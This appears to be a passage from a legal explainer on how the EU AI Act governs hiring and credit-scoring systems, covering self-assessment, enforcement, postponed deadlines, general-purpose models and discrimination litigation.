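The provider of a hiring or credit system carries out the required conformity assessment itself. It reviews its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. The Act also provides for outside assessors, called notified bodies, but among the uses on this part of the high-risk list they currently assess only biometric systems, as the 2026 regulation confirms.

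This self-assessment falls well short of an independent audit. The provider chooses the test, the groups and the data, decides whether the result is acceptable, and does not have to publish impact ratios. New York City's law requires an outside auditor and published ratios, but the audit covers little else. A European provider must also examine data quality, accuracy and oversight, but nobody outside the company verifies the work before the product goes on sale.

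National market surveillance authorities can check compliance afterwards by demanding documentation, and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. Financial supervisors normally do this for banks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a résumé-ranking product that Google built on Gemini, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's product built on the same model.

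Equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through these authorities. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system discriminates, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This test would be the closest thing to an independent audit, but it depends on someone first suspecting a problem.

### The dates now in force

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause.

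| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for hiring and credit systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed only the chapter sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A company that received a request for an explanation today would probably refuse it on that ground.

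Private companies' older systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same system to new customers without meeting the duties, which gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline. The exemption is probably less useful for a product built on a language model than for a conventional scorecard, because developers often retire language models, and replacing the underlying model seems to be a significant change. It is unclear whether rewriting the prompt is one too.

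### Building on a general-purpose model

A lender that connects a general-purpose model to its application system and prompts it to rate borrowers has put a credit scoring system into service under its own name. It is therefore both provider and deployer, and will have both sets of duties. An employer may also become a provider without intending to, because under Article 25 anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's role. A recruiter who regularly pastes résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose in this way on her employer's behalf.

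The lender would then have to answer for a model whose training data it has never seen. The 2026 amendments help somewhat by requiring the original developer to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply to a developer that has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that ignored such a clause would have all the provider's duties with little of the information needed to fulfil them. Before choosing a model, a lender should check that the developer permits credit scoring and will agree in writing to support it.

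### The AI Act in a discrimination case

Complying with the AI Act is not a defence to a discrimination claim. The Act's preamble states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. The Estonian commissioner similarly wrote that permission to process data under data protection law does not justify using them to discriminate.

The paperwork can still help an employer or lender defend its model in court, since accuracy figures and bias tests are the natural evidence, though they may not be sufficient. A provider could measure a ratio of 0.73, reduce the disparity slightly, record that it found the remaining disparity acceptable and declare that the system conforms. A court could then ask why a different prompt would not have done better, and the defendant would need evidence beyond the declaration to answer.

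A breach does not prove discrimination either. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that a breach had caused the harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025, so national courts must decide how much weight to give each breach as evidence. Failing to register a system is no evidence of how it treats women. Failing to test for bias or keep logs is more serious, because the company may then have no evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination. Refusing to give an explanation that the law requires could also help establish that presumption, as an employer's silence can under *Meister*.

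A claimant cannot demand the provider's technical file under the Act. Her best option is to persuade an equality body to request it, but the Act does not require providers to compile one until December 2027.
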